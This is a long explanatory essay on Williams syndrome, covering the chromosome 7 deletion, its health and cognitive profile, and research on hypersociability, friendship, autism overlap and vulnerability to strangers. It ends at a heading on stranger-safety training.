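# Williams syndrome and the excess of social drive

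## What is Williams syndrome, and what would count as an excess of social drive?

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition that affects the heart and blood vessels, growth, learning and personality. People who have it are missing a short stretch of DNA from one of their two copies of chromosome 7, which leaves them without one copy of about 26 genes. Most have some intellectual disability, most have narrowed arteries, and nearly all are unusually friendly, to strangers as well as to people they know. Researchers call this hypersociability, an unusually strong tendency to approach and engage other people. The condition interests researchers who study where social motives come from, because a small genetic change in a known place seems to strengthen one of those motives.

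### The missing stretch of chromosome 7

Geneticists write the location as 7q11.23, meaning band 11.23 on the long arm (q) of chromosome 7. In about 95% of cases, the missing piece is roughly 1.5 million base pairs (letters of the DNA code) long, or about 1% of the chromosome. In another 4%, it is slightly longer, at 1.8 million, according to *WBSCR Locus*, a review of the region in humans and domestic animals (Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues, 2025). In the remaining 1%, its size varies.

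Unrelated people with Williams syndrome are missing the same piece of DNA because of the sequences on either side of it, as Kozel, Barak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Williams syndrome*. Blocks of DNA flank the region, each hundreds of thousands of base pairs long. They are near-copies of one another, with stretches more than 99% identical. When the body makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of each chromosome line up and swap matching segments. Because the blocks are so similar, the block on one side of the region can pair by mistake with the block on the far side in the partner chromosome. If the chromosomes swap segments there, one loses everything between the blocks and the other carries it twice. A child conceived with the shorter chromosome has Williams syndrome, and a child conceived with the longer one has the reverse condition, 7q11.23 duplication syndrome.

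The swap deletes the segment between the two blocks only if they point the same way. *No significantly increased frequency of the inversion polymorphism at the WBS-critical region* explains that when they point in opposite directions, the swap flips the segment instead. About 6% of people carry such a flip without any symptoms. Morris (1999), in the clinical reference entry *Williams Syndrome* (updated 2023), puts the share at about 25% among parents in whom a deletion arose, which would make the flip a risk factor. The German comparison in *No significantly increased frequency* found no significant difference between parents and the general population. The disagreement makes little practical difference to families, since even on Morris's figures a carrier has only a 1 in 1,750 chance of having a child with the syndrome.

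Most deletions are new, meaning that the parents don't carry them. Kozel and colleagues report no link with parental age and no known non-genetic cause. Each child of a person with the syndrome has a 50% chance of inheriting the deletion, and everyone who inherits it shows the condition in some form.

Geneticists call this a hemizygous deletion, meaning that the other chromosome 7 still carries a working copy of every gene in the stretch. The body still makes the proteins, often in smaller amounts, because the number of working copies of a gene, called gene dosage, often determines how much of its protein the body makes. Reviews disagree on how many genes the deletion covers. Kozel and colleagues count 25 to 27, while Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, count 26 to 28. The longer deletion accounts for two of the extra genes.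 Researchers most often link the friendliness to GTF2I, one of the genes in the region.

The usual figure for how common the syndrome is, about 1 in 7,500 births, comes from Norway. Strømme, Bjømstad and Ramstad (2002), in *Prevalence Estimation of Williams Syndrome*, combined a study of 30,037 children with a national survey of known cases and found four children who met their criteria. A count that small is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 28,000. Other estimates are as low as 1 in 20,000. The Norwegian figure is still the best single guess because it is based on a defined population of children rather than on patients who reached a specialist clinic.

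### From heart murmurs to a DNA test

The doctors who first described the syndrome were not looking at behaviour. In 1961 the New Zealand doctor John Williams and colleagues reported four patients who shared a narrowing of the aorta just above the heart, an intellectual disability and a similar face. The German physician Alois Beuren added three more in 1962, and many European doctors still call it "Williams-Beuren syndrome". Morris notes that in early accounts, kidney and hormone specialists described unexplained high calcium in infants, while cardiologists described a disease of the aorta. Doctors took time to recognise that both groups were describing the same syndrome.

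Researchers found the genetic cause in 1993. The same narrowing of the aorta also runs in some families with no other sign of the syndrome, and geneticists had traced that form to the gene for elastin, the protein that lets arteries stretch and recoil. Researchers therefore looked for the elastin gene in people with Williams syndrome, using a fluorescent probe that sticks to the gene and shows up under a microscope. The probe should show two spots of light, one for the gene on each copy of chromosome 7. The nine cases they examined, four from affected families and five isolated, were each missing one copy of the gene.

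The elastin gene explains the artery problems in Williams syndrome but very little else. People with a fault in that gene alone typically have blood vessel and connective tissue problems without the rest of the syndrome. The friendliness must therefore involve other genes in the same stretch of DNA.

Doctors now diagnose Williams syndrome with a DNA test, so friendliness is a trait researchers have observed in people with the deletion, not part of the definition. If doctors had defined the syndrome by personality, saying that people with Williams syndrome are very sociable would be nearly circular. There is still some selection in who gets tested, because a clinician needs a reason to order the test, but that reason is often a heart murmur or a delay in walking or talking.

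### Health, thinking and temperament

According to Morris, 80% of people with Williams syndrome have some arterial narrowing and about half have high blood pressure. Heart disease is the main threat to life. In one group of 293 people with the syndrome, the rate of sudden death was 1 per 1,000 patient-years, 25 to 100 times the rate among others of the same age. High blood calcium in infancy, short stature, hearing loss and diabetes in adulthood are also common.

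About three quarters of people with the syndrome have an intellectual disability, usually a mild one. Chen and colleagues give an average IQ of 50 to 60, with a range from 40 to 100 (the general population average is 100). Abilities are uneven across areas. Speech starts late, but vocabulary and the ability to repeat back what one has heard end up better than overall ability would predict, while grammar is about as good as expected. According to Kozel and colleagues, irony, metaphor, keeping to a topic and noticing that one has not understood something are all well below the expected level, so a fluent talker may have missed much of the conversation. The weakest area is building or drawing things in space, such as handwriting or copying a pattern of blocks.

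Anxiety is very common in people with Williams syndrome, but most of it is not about other people. Morris reports non-social anxiety in 80%, most often a specific phobia, and oversensitivity to sound in 90%. They are therefore not fearless in general, so their ease with strangers is hard to attribute to a calm temperament. About 65% have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and fewer than one in ten adults live independently.

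Kozel and colleagues print an interview with a 30-year-old Australian woman they call Molly. She works three days a week and enjoys softball and line dancing. She cannot tie her shoelaces, so she wears elastic ones. Asked what is good about having the syndrome, she mentions making people laugh and hearing older people's stories. She also complains that doctors talk to her mother instead of to her, and that "some people don't realise it is hard to always be happy". Her last remark is a reason for caution in studying social drive, because a drive concerns what a person finds rewarding, and an observer who sees only cheerful behaviour has to infer that.

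### Drive and learning

A social drive is an innate tendency to find contact with others, or their approval, rewarding in itself. A salesman who chats only to earn a commission would not be an example. "Innate" means that the tendency develops without being taught, though experience shapes it. Hunger is similar, in that a newborn wants milk without being taught to but takes years to learn a cuisine. People likewise have to learn who counts as a friend, how close to stand, what to tell a bus driver and which offers to refuse.

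Behaviour reflects both social drive and learned social rules, which complicates any claim about Williams syndrome. Someone who hugs a stranger may have a strong drive, or may not have learned the local rule about strangers well. The second explanation deserves to be taken seriously because intellectual disability is so common in the syndrome. The genetic cause does not rule it out, since missing genes could impair learning as easily as they could raise a drive.

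Kozel and colleagues describe the behavioural profile as consistent across Western and Eastern cultures, although customs about touch and strangers vary widely, which is some evidence that the profile is innate. This evidence is limited, because the same review notes that nearly all studies of the syndrome describe white participants.

The direction of social mistakes in Williams syndrome also suggests an excess of social drive. A general difficulty with learning social rules should make someone too reserved with some people and too forward with others, but people with Williams syndrome mostly err by being too forward. A sceptic could fairly reply that rules about strangers mostly call for restraint, so anyone who fails to learn them will be too forward. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare people with Williams syndrome to people who have similar learning difficulties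 but a different genetic condition.

### Three things "excess" could mean

Shepelev and colleagues picture sociability as a bell curve, with too little at one end and too much at the other. A place at the end of the curve shows that a trait is rare, but calling it an error requires saying what the trait is for. A social drive plausibly exists to secure care, company and allies at a tolerable risk. It errs by excess when it is too strong, or triggered too widely, for that purpose, and by deficiency when it is too weak, or triggered too narrowly, to secure the contact a person needs. This is a judgement about how well the drive serves a function such as staying safe, not about the person's worth. The same friendliness may be a pleasure to everyone in a setting where no one means harm.

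The single curve also doesn't account for people who have both conditions. Shepelev and colleagues place autism at the low end and Williams syndrome at the high end, yet by Morris's figures 10% to 20% of people with Williams syndrome also meet the criteria for autism. Most of them fit a subtype that clinicians call "active but odd", meaning roughly that they seek people out but in unusual ways. Wanting contact and managing it well are evidently separate, so one scale cannot represent both.

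At least three different faults could produce the same over-friendly behaviour.

Social contact could be too rewarding. Company would then feel better to people with Williams syndrome than it does to others, and they would more often choose it over being cautious or finishing a task. The difference should appear with family and old friends as well as with strangers, and they should put unusual effort into getting contact.

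Alternatively, the drive could be of ordinary strength but have too many triggers. Most young children come to treat familiar and unfamiliar adults differently. If a stranger's face triggers the welcome that other children reserve for a parent, the child may want company no more than they do but meet far more people who seem to offer it.

The third possibility is that the social drive is normal but the restraints on it are weak. Many people feel some wish to talk to a stranger on a train but say nothing, partly because of social fear (wariness set off by people, as distinct from heights or loud noises) and partly because of response inhibition (the ability to hold back an action one is inclined to take). If either were weak, an ordinary drive would produce unusually social behaviour. The high rate of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in Williams syndrome makes this a serious candidate.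 Strictly speaking, it would be an excess of social behaviour rather than of social drive.

Researchers do not keep these faults apart. Kozel and colleagues treat "hypersociability" as another name for social disinhibition, which suggests weak restraint. Chen and colleagues define it by heightened social motivation, which suggests a strong reward. Each usage implies a cause, so it is safer to use the word only for the behaviour and leave the cause open. The same person may also have more than one of these faults.

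The question is whether people with Williams syndrome have an excessive social drive. If the drive itself is too strong or too widely triggered, then how much a person wants company depends in part on an innate level of drive, which the loss of one copy of a few genes can raise too far. Teaching would then have to work against a persistent desire for company. If the problem is instead weak wariness and restraint, the drive may be much the same in everyone, and the syndrome would be better evidence of how much ordinary sociability depends on those limits.

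## How do people with Williams syndrome behave towards strangers and friends?

Accounts of Williams syndrome describe similar behaviour at every age. Babies stare at faces, toddlers go to anyone, and adults greet strangers as if they already knew them. A stronger wish for company, a wider set of triggers or weaker restraint could each produce this behaviour. We can better distinguish these explanations by looking at whom people with the syndrome approach, what prompts them, and whether they act the same way with people they know.

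### Infants and toddlers

Infants and toddlers with Williams syndrome stare into strangers' faces in a way that children with other developmental disabilities do not, according to *Defining the social phenotype in Williams syndrome*, a 2008 review by Järvinen-Pasley, Bellugi and colleagues. The review draws mainly on the team's own research at the Salk Institute in California. In one experiment, the researchers put an attractive toy behind a plastic barrier to see how toddlers handle frustration. Many typically developing children grabbed the barrier. The toddlers with Williams syndrome tended to gaze into the experimenter's eyes, smile and try to start an exchange, so the team could not collect any data on frustration for many of them.

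These toddlers may find faces more rewarding than toys, or they may just be slow to look away. In *Social approach in preschool children with Williams syndrome* (2010), Dodd, Porter and colleagues cite eye-tracking experiments by Riby and Hancock. People with Williams syndrome looked at faces for longer than usual, but faces did not initially catch their attention unusually strongly. A later eye-tracking study, *Williams syndrome: reduced orienting to other's eyes in a hypersocial phenotype* (2022), compared 37 people with the syndrome, aged 9 to 53, with 167 typically developing people. Typically developing children and adults looked to the eyes sooner and more often than to the mouth, while the group with Williams syndrome had no such preference. A strong interest in other people should, if anything, draw more attention to the eyes, so long looking at faces is fairly weak evidence of a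 strong social drive.

Watching toddlers play gives better evidence. Doyle and colleagues observed eight toddlers with Williams syndrome and eight with Down syndrome, another genetic condition that causes intellectual disability, all about three years old. Each child played with a parent and with an unfamiliar adult. The toddlers with Williams syndrome made more eye contact with the unfamiliar adult than with their parent, while those with Down syndrome looked at the two about equally. The toddlers with Williams syndrome also stayed closer to both adults, and spent more time in one-to-one exchanges with both, than the toddlers with Down syndrome did.

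The children's closeness to both adults suggests that they find company in general more rewarding. Their extra interest in the new adult fits better with a drive that strangers trigger unusually easily, although novelty may explain some of it, since a parent is around all day and a new person isn't. The study can't settle which explanation is better, because each group had only eight children, there were no typically developing children for comparison, and the details come only from a conference abstract.

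Doyle and colleagues also recorded how the children used toys. In a three-way exchange, a child and an adult pay attention to the same object, which is one way young children learn words. The toddlers with Williams syndrome had more of these exchanges with the new adult than with their parent, but they soon left out the toy and interacted only with the adult. Järvinen-Pasley and colleagues suggest that the children used the toy mostly to get the adult's attention. It could also be that these children have trouble sharing attention between a person and an object.

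### What parents report

Much of the evidence on older children and adults comes from their parents. The Salk Institute Sociability Questionnaire, written to collect parents' reports, asks how readily the person approaches familiar and unfamiliar people, how they behave in company, how well they remember names and faces, how eager they are to please, how much empathy they show and how often other people approach them. The answers give an overall sociability score and separate scores for emotional behaviour, approaching strangers and approaching familiar people.

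In a 2004 study titled after the phrase "Everybody in the world is my friend", Doyle and colleagues gave the questionnaire to parents of children aged 1 to 12 who had Williams syndrome, had Down syndrome or were developing typically. With all ages combined, parents rated the children with Williams syndrome highest on every measure. In each of three age bands (1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 13), children with Williams syndrome scored above typically developing children on overall sociability and on approaching strangers. They also scored above children with Down syndrome, except that in the oldest band the two groups did not differ reliably in how readily they approached strangers.

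The comparison with Down syndrome tests whether learning difficulties alone explain the over-friendliness. If they did, children with Down syndrome should be about as forward with strangers as children with Williams syndrome, but up to the age of seven they are clearly less so. The study didn't detect a difference among older children, perhaps because children with Williams syndrome learn some caution by then or children with Down syndrome become more forward. It may also have included too few older children to detect one.

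Jones and colleagues (2000) gave the same questionnaire to parents of 20 teenagers and young adults with Williams syndrome, 20 with Down syndrome, 20 with autism and 15 with no condition. The groups' average ages were between 17 and 19. Parents rated the Williams syndrome group as the most sociable and the autism group as the least. On willingness to approach others, the Down syndrome group came second, above the typical group, and all the differences between groups were statistically significant. *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome* gives two of the parents' descriptions. One man with autism needed a prompt to say hello, while one with Williams syndrome was happy to meet people and asked a lot of questions.

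By 2008 the Salk group had questionnaires on more than 200 people with Williams syndrome, aged 1 to 52, and they showed the same pattern. Järvinen-Pasley and colleagues conclude that behaviour towards unfamiliar people is what sets the syndrome apart. That would favour a social drive with too many triggers over one that is too strong towards everyone, but most children already approach their family freely, so a questionnaire has little room to record a child who does it even more.

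Dodd and colleagues note that parents who have read about the syndrome's reputation may come to see it in their child. But among the ten preschool children with the syndrome in their study, those whose parents described them as less shy with adults were also quicker to engage with a real stranger, and the correlation was strong (about 0.7). So parents can tell which children are more forward, though as a group they may still exaggerate.

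### Rating photographs of strangers

Researchers have also asked people with Williams syndrome for approachability ratings, which measure how willing they say they are to go up and talk to a person in a photograph. *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* describes the most relevant version of this task. The researchers choose 42 photographs from a pool of 100 unfamiliar faces that typical adults had already rated, half from the more positively rated faces and half from the more negatively rated ones. The participant sees the photographs one at a time, in black and white, and imagines meeting each person on a street. They then rate how much they would want to walk up and start a conversation, from −2 (very unapproachable) to +2 (very approachable).

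Someone who rates the pleasant faces highly may just be friendlier than average. High ratings for the unpleasant faces are more worrying, because they suggest that the person is unaffected by a warning that other people notice.

Bellugi and colleagues (1999) gave this task to 26 people with Williams syndrome, with an average age of 23.6, and to two comparison groups: 26 people of the same age and 26 of the same mental age, meaning they perform similarly on tests of thinking. The group with Williams syndrome rated both the pleasant and the unpleasant faces as more approachable than either comparison group did. The two comparison groups gave similar ratings, so a lower mental age does not by itself make strangers look more approachable.

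The result for unpleasant faces has not held up well. Frigerio and colleagues (2006), in *Is everybody always my friend?*, used faces with emotional expressions. People with Williams syndrome rated happy faces as more approachable than the comparison group did and rated the less approachable faces lower, so they distinguished between the faces more sharply. Frigerio and colleagues concluded that people with the syndrome can judge whom to approach but have difficulty holding back a strong urge to interact.

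In a later experiment, Martens and colleagues got a result closer to the one from 1999. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques*, a review, reports that their participants with Williams syndrome were more likely than others of the same age to consider approaching people with untrustworthy faces, and to decide to do so. The comparison group matched them only in age, so the difference could partly reflect intellectual disability.

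The studies may disagree because they used different kinds of faces. An angry expression is an obvious signal, and even small children learn what it means. Looking untrustworthy is a subtler signal, and the photographs in the 1999 study were also sorted by general impression. People with Williams syndrome may respond to anger but miss these subtler signals. That would fit all three results, but it is a guess until someone shows both kinds of face to the same people.

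In *Affiliative behavior in Williams syndrome* (2010), the Salk group tried to connect the ratings to everyday life. They collected approachability ratings, asked parents and others how sociable each participant was, and tested how well participants could name emotions. People with Williams syndrome were described as more sociable than typical adults, rated strangers as more approachable and were worse at naming emotions. Those who were worst at naming emotions also tended to be the most willing to approach people. The researchers suggested that hypersociability may come partly from misreading faces, and less from a general bias towards approaching people.

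There are reasons to doubt this. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence was preliminary and did not reach statistical significance. Järvinen-Pasley and colleagues also report that people with the syndrome recognise emotions in faces and voices about as well as others of the same mental age. The mental-age group in the 1999 study did not give strangers high approachability ratings, which suggests that this level of skill is not enough to make strangers seem approachable.

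### Meeting a real stranger

A more basic weakness of ratings is that they record what people think they would do. Dodd and colleagues therefore watched what preschool children did when a stranger walked in. The ten children with Williams syndrome were all those aged 3 to 6 known to the Australian Williams syndrome association. They had an average age of four and a half and an average mental age of two years and eight months. The researchers compared them with two groups of ten typically developing children, one matched for age and sex and the other for mental age and sex.

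Each child came into a playroom with a parent, who had been told to stay neutral. After three minutes of play, a young woman came in, sat in the far corner and avoided eye contact for 30 seconds. She then looked at the child and said hello. Thirty seconds later, she brought in toys and invited the child to play. They then played hide and seek, with a cupboard as the suggested hiding place, which none of the thirty children minded. Finally, a second woman came in wearing a burqa that hid her face and eyes completely. She too sat in silence for 30 seconds, said hello, and stayed for another minute and a half.

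Before the first woman said hello, only children with Williams syndrome engaged with her, defined as smiling or waving at her, touching her, talking to her or playing with her. Six of the ten must have done so, because Dodd and colleagues report a p-value of 0.031, which an exact test gives when six of ten pairs differ, all in the same direction. Once she had said hello, some of the other children joined in, and the gap between the children with Williams syndrome and those of the same age was no longer statistically significant. When the toys came out, nearly every child played with her, and the groups did not differ. At least over a few minutes, children with Williams syndrome stand out because they start the interaction without an invitation.

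Covering the stranger's face with a burqa made no measurable difference to any of the groups. The children with Williams syndrome again spent more time engaged with the stranger than either comparison group. This counts against the idea that an attraction to faces draws them to people, and also against the misreading explanation, since a burqa hides facial expressions. But the children always met the woman in the burqa last, just after a good time with another stranger, which may have made all of them bolder.

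The results are less clear on whether the cause is a strong drive or weak restraint. Dodd and colleagues think the mere sight of a stranger may be enough to motivate these children. They also found that the children with Williams syndrome took to the playroom equipment faster than children of the same mental age and spent less time within arm's reach of their parent. That suggests a broader lack of inhibition, although they were no bolder than typical children of their own age. The study also had no group with another developmental condition, so it can't separate the effects of the syndrome from those of intellectual disability as clearly as the questionnaires can.

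Adults may behave quite differently. *Social approachability behaviour of adults with Williams syndrome tested in observational study*, a summary on the health research website National Elf Service, describes a study in which adults showed little desire to approach and engage a stranger, even when they had said that they would like to. The researchers suggested that the adults had learned not to talk to strangers. If so, at least some adults can hold back even when they want to approach someone. Anxiety is another possible reason. *Heterogeneity of Autism Characteristics in Genetic Syndromes*, a review, reports that anxiety in Williams syndrome increases with age and lowers social motivation. In either case, adults' ratings of photographs are a poor guide to how they will behave towards a stranger in person.

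### Many contacts, few friends

People with Williams syndrome tend to approach everyone, but according to most accounts they have few friends. Järvinen-Pasley and colleagues cite studies in which children with Williams syndrome had trouble making and keeping friends of their own age, preferred the company of adults and were often isolated at school. In *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome*, by Gillooly and colleagues, both parents and children described difficulties with friendship.

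The usual explanation is that people with Williams syndrome want contact but have trouble managing it well. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (2024) describes them as high in social motivation, meaning the desire for interaction and the reward from it, and low in social cognition, the ability to understand other people. Saying hello takes mostly motivation, but friendship also requires noticing when the other person is bored or hurt, letting them choose the game, and remembering a week later what upset them.

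People with Williams syndrome have difficulty with several of these skills. They do no better than others of the same mental age at working out what one person believes about another person's thoughts, which is often necessary for understanding a joke or a playground quarrel. In *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, Katsarou and Kyvrakidou (2026) reviewed nine studies. The most consistent finding was difficulty with the social use of language: taking turns, staying on topic and fitting what one says to the situation. In one study that followed 14 children over time, these difficulties persisted.

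Losh and colleagues asked 30 school-age children with Williams syndrome, and 30 typically developing children of the same age, to tell the story of a wordless picture book about a boy's missing frog. The children with Williams syndrome made more grammatical errors and used simpler sentences, but they did far more to hold the listener's attention, using sound effects, characters' voices, emphasis and exclamations like "Lo and behold!" In conversation, this style is likely to charm an adult who has just met the child, but another eight-year-old who wants a turn to talk may be less patient.

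Adults also make conversation easier by asking questions, overlooking abrupt changes of subject and rarely expecting much in return, which may be why children with the syndrome prefer them. Friendship with other children has to be mutual, so these children's shortage of friends depends partly on how classmates treat them.

The lack of friends does not prove that the drive is excessive. A child with an ordinary wish for company and the same difficulty with conversation might have just as few friends, and would probably attract less attention for it. The friendship studies do show that approaching people more often does not lead to more lasting relationships, which are presumably the purpose of a social drive. The same openness also exposes people with the syndrome to exploitation.

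### Variation between people and the overlap with autism

In the parents' questionnaires, people with Williams syndrome and autistic people were at opposite ends on willingness to approach others, which helps explain why researchers often describe Williams syndrome as the social opposite of autism. But the two groups often have similar difficulties with conversation and give and take. One of the studies in Katsarou and Kyvrakidou's review found that children with Williams syndrome had problems with conversation that overlapped with those of autistic children. Another found that, despite their sociability, children with Williams syndrome managed everyday life no better overall than autistic children did.

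*Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome* (2024) shows most clearly how the two profiles combine. The adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome made frequent social overtures, and their smiles, eye contact and facial expressions were typical. But most were unusual in how they made those overtures, how well they held back and how they kept up their side of a conversation. Many also had repetitive habits or intense preoccupations. In interviews about their behaviour, they showed about as many difficulties with communication and reciprocity as a comparison group with autism, but only 12.5% of those with Williams syndrome met the full criteria for an autism diagnosis.

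Other estimates are much higher. *Heterogeneity of Autism Characteristics* gives 30% to 35% for studies that used the ADOS, a standard session in which a clinician observes how someone plays and talks. According to the same review, these figures may be too high because the session also picks up repetitive behaviour and difficulties with imagination and gesture that may be part of Williams syndrome itself. Intellectual disability can also raise scores on autism tests, and Katsarou and Kyvrakidou note that several of the studies they reviewed did not adequately control for it.

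Katsarou and Kyvrakidou's review has other weaknesses. Its search for studies ended in 2022, some of its evidence comes from student theses, and they registered their plan only after they had finished the analysis. They treat the evidence on conversation as fairly solid and the evidence on how many people also have autism as much less solid, which seems right. Even though the exact percentage is uncertain, the idea that Williams syndrome and autism are opposites can harm families, because a clinician who believes it may see a friendly child and never check for autism.

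People with Williams syndrome also differ from one another in friendliness. Järvinen-Pasley and colleagues report wide variation in approachability ratings within the syndrome, so a high average does not mean that everyone is eager to talk to every stranger. Since nearly everyone with the syndrome is missing the same genes, most of this variation must have other causes, such as the rest of a person's DNA, their upbringing or what they have learned about strangers. Little, Riby and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity of Social Approach Behaviour in Williams syndrome*, examined whether some of the variation is due to differences in response inhibition, the ability to hold back.

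## What harm follows, and how far can teaching prevent it?

Social vulnerability is the risk that other people will deceive, exploit, bully or abuse someone. Parents of people with Williams syndrome worry about it a good deal, and many have tried to teach their children to be careful. Jones and colleagues wrote in 2000 that some parents had tried without success to train a child not to talk to strangers. Fisher (2014), in *Evaluation of a stranger safety training programme for adults with Williams syndrome*, points out that some researchers went on to speculate that people with the syndrome cannot learn to respond safely to strangers. If that were true, the drive behind their friendliness would have to be very strong, or the restraints on it very weak.

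### How often people come to harm

Fisher, Moskowitz and Hodapp published the most direct comparison between conditions in 2013. They questioned 103 parents and guardians of adolescents and adults whose average age was about 24 or 25. Of the people being cared for, 38 had Williams syndrome, 36 had Down syndrome and 29 were autistic. According to *Socially vulnerable need specific interventions to stop abuse*, a news report on the study in The Hospitalist, 73% of the parents and guardians described at least one occasion when someone had victimised the person they cared for. Teasing or persuasion came up in 35% of cases, theft or other money trouble in 32%, and physical or sexual abuse in 21%.

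The rates were roughly equal in the three groups. This is surprising if indiscriminate friendliness is a major cause of harm, because parents rate autistic people as the least willing to approach others, so we would expect them to be harmed less often.

One explanation is that the groups are similarly vulnerable overall, but for different reasons. Parents said that people with Down syndrome were smaller than others their age and looked different, which may mark them out as targets. Autistic people had fewer friends to protect them. People with Williams syndrome were more aware of risk than the other two groups, and more likely to tell a parent or someone in authority when something questionable happened. But their parents were also the most likely to leave them alone for long periods and to let them spend time unsupervised with people of the opposite sex, which may have cancelled out the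 benefit of their greater awareness.

The survey probably missed some incidents, because parents can report only the ones they know about. It also had no comparison group without a disability, so it can't show how much the syndrome raises the risk above the ordinary level.

Lough (2016), in *Social vulnerability in Williams syndrome*, gave adults with the syndrome and their parents the same questionnaire, and the adults consistently rated themselves as less vulnerable than their parents did. The parents' ratings may be more accurate, because in the observational study of adults and strangers summarised by National Elf Service, parents predicted the adults' behaviour better than the adults themselves did. However, predicting whether someone will approach a stranger is easier than judging how dangerous that would be, and a worried parent could overstate the danger.

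### Separating friendliness from other causes

Jawaid, Riby and colleagues (2012), in *'Too withdrawn' or 'too friendly'*, suggested that vulnerability in both Williams syndrome and autism comes from intellectual disability combined with unusual social understanding. Ridley, Riby and Leekam (2020), in *A cross-syndrome approach to the social phenotype of neurodevelopmental disorders*, tested this on a wider range of conditions, adding attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and fragile X syndrome, another genetic cause of intellectual disability. They asked 262 parents in the UK nine questions from Fisher's questionnaire about children aged 4 to 17, and asked which of several descriptions best fitted how the child dealt with other people. One described a child who actively approaches people, but usually inappropriately.

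| Group | Children | With an intellectual disability | Approach people actively but inappropriately | Average vulnerability score (0 to 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams syndrome | 29 | 90% | 52% | 17.1 |
| Autism | 29 | 21% | 49% | 17.8 |
| Fragile X syndrome | 18 | 89% | 18% | 16.8 |
| ADHD | 36 | 28% | 36% | 14.8 |
| Typically developing | 150 | 0% | 4% | 6.1 |

Parents rated children with any of the four conditions as far more vulnerable than typically developing children, and the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. Intellectual disability can't be the main reason, because few of the autistic children had it, yet they scored as high as the children with Williams syndrome. Over-friendliness can't be the main reason either. Few of the children with fragile X syndrome approached people in the forward way common in Williams syndrome, yet their parents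 rated them as about equally vulnerable. Across the whole sample, forward children and aloof children both averaged 16.7.

These children may all find the give and take of social life difficult. Ridley (2024), in *Sociability and Social Vulnerability in Williams Syndrome*, found that difficulty with social reciprocity predicted vulnerability in young people with the syndrome. Problems with planning and self-control were also associated with vulnerability. On this account, friendliness brings people with the syndrome into more encounters with strangers, and their trouble managing those encounters makes them easier to take advantage of.

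However, the comparison between conditions is too coarse to rule out a separate effect of friendliness. Parents supplied both sets of answers, so a generally worried parent could raise both scores. Nearly all the children with Williams syndrome had an intellectual disability, so the syndrome group had almost no children without one for comparison. Fisher's full questionnaire covers bullying as well as gullibility, so a withdrawn child who is bullied and a trusting child who is easily fooled could get similar scores.

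Lough's experiments with children come closer to isolating trust. Children with Williams syndrome stood as close to a stranger as to a parent, while typically developing children stood at different distances from the two. In a task where children chose how many tokens to invest, those with the syndrome showed more trust than typically developing children of the same mental age. A low mental age therefore doesn't fully explain the extra trust, although this comparison doesn't show whether children with other developmental conditions would trust as much. The children with Williams syndrome also had trouble telling trustworthy from untrustworthy faces.

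Other people's behaviour matters at least as much as any of these traits. A friendly child in a kind classroom may come to no harm. Ridley and colleagues call for experiments that separate the effects of a child's style from the effects of how others treat the child, such as taunting them or using them for favours. The adults whom Ridley interviewed about friendship described bad experiences with other pupils at school. Changing those pupils' behaviour could have spared the interviewees some harm without making them less friendly.

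Depending on carers could also be a risk, because someone who needs help with money has to trust whoever provides it. In the 2013 survey, though, Fisher linked vulnerability in Williams syndrome to time away from parents.

### Meeting people online

The best evidence that friendliness itself matters comes from comparing different risks in the same people, since their intellectual disability is the same for every question. In *Internet use and online safety in adults with Williams syndrome*, Lough and Fisher (2016) questioned 28 adults at a summer camp, with an average age of nearly 28, and their parents. Most of the adults were online daily or almost daily. Of the 23 who used social media, 18 talked to people they didn't know in real life, 13 had a public Facebook profile, and 7 gave their address on it. They had 655 Facebook friends on average.

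Lough and Fisher then described 12 situations to the 27 participants who used the internet. Each had three possible answers, which were roughly to agree, to put the person off for now, or to refuse. In one situation, the participant has met Alex online, they have a lot in common, and Alex wants to meet up. Ten participants (37%) said they would make plans to meet as soon as possible. Eight would go to the house of someone they knew only from an online game, and nine would send a photograph of themselves to an online contact who wanted to date them. Only two would give out their bank account details, and only two would share a password.

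On a scale from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk), the average answer was 1.65 for the social situations and 1.37 for the others. Situations that involved meeting someone in person scored highest, at 1.85. IQ was unrelated to the answers. These adults were more tempted by company, as a strong social drive would predict. If they were simply gullible, they should have been about as ready to hand over bank details as to meet a stranger.

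Another possible explanation is that the participants had learned the rule about account details especially well, because parents and banks repeat it constantly. Six of the 27 would pay to enter a competition, which suggests that participants were less careful with money when the request was less familiar.

The study also had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how unusual the answers were. Lough and Fisher cite surveys in which 9% to over 40% of young internet users had met someone they first encountered online. The questionnaire treated refusing to meet Alex as the only low-risk choice, so a participant who would have suggested a busy café and brought a friend had no way to say so.

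### What young people know about strangers

People with Williams syndrome might go along with strangers because they don't know the danger, or because they know it and go anyway. Teaching should be much easier in the first case. In *Stranger Danger Awareness in Williams syndrome*, Riby, Kirk and colleagues (2014) tested this knowledge by showing two short silent films to 16 young people with the syndrome, aged 8 to 17. The comparison group was 16 typically developing children with the same verbal ability, who were on average more than four years younger.

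In the first film, a man approaches a boy in a playground and asks for help finding a lost dog. In the second, a man in a car tells some boys on bicycles that a mother has had an accident and that they should come with him. The experimenter explained each story, then asked what the children in the film should do and why. Participants also had to say what a stranger is and what they knew about stranger danger. Sensible answers earned points, with more for giving a good reason.

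The young people with Williams syndrome scored 27% on average, compared with 60% for the younger children. In one scenario, a man asked a boy to find his lost dog. An eight-year-old girl with the syndrome thought the boy should go, because the man had lost his dog. A typically developing boy of the same age said he shouldn't, "because he might be tricking him".

Participants with Williams syndrome scored from 0 to 64%, and some gave careful answers. One 13-year-old said the boy in the second film should go and check on his mother himself. Some typically developing six- and seven-year-olds would have got into the car. Because participants earned marks for giving reasons, a young person who knew to refuse but couldn't explain why would have lost marks.

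Among participants with Williams syndrome, the older ones did no better than the younger ones. If ordinary experience taught caution, the older ones should have done better, although 16 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement with age. The study had no group with another developmental condition, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is particular to Williams syndrome. It does suggest that many teenagers with the syndrome haven't learned a rule that most younger children can already state.

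### Training adults with a staged stranger

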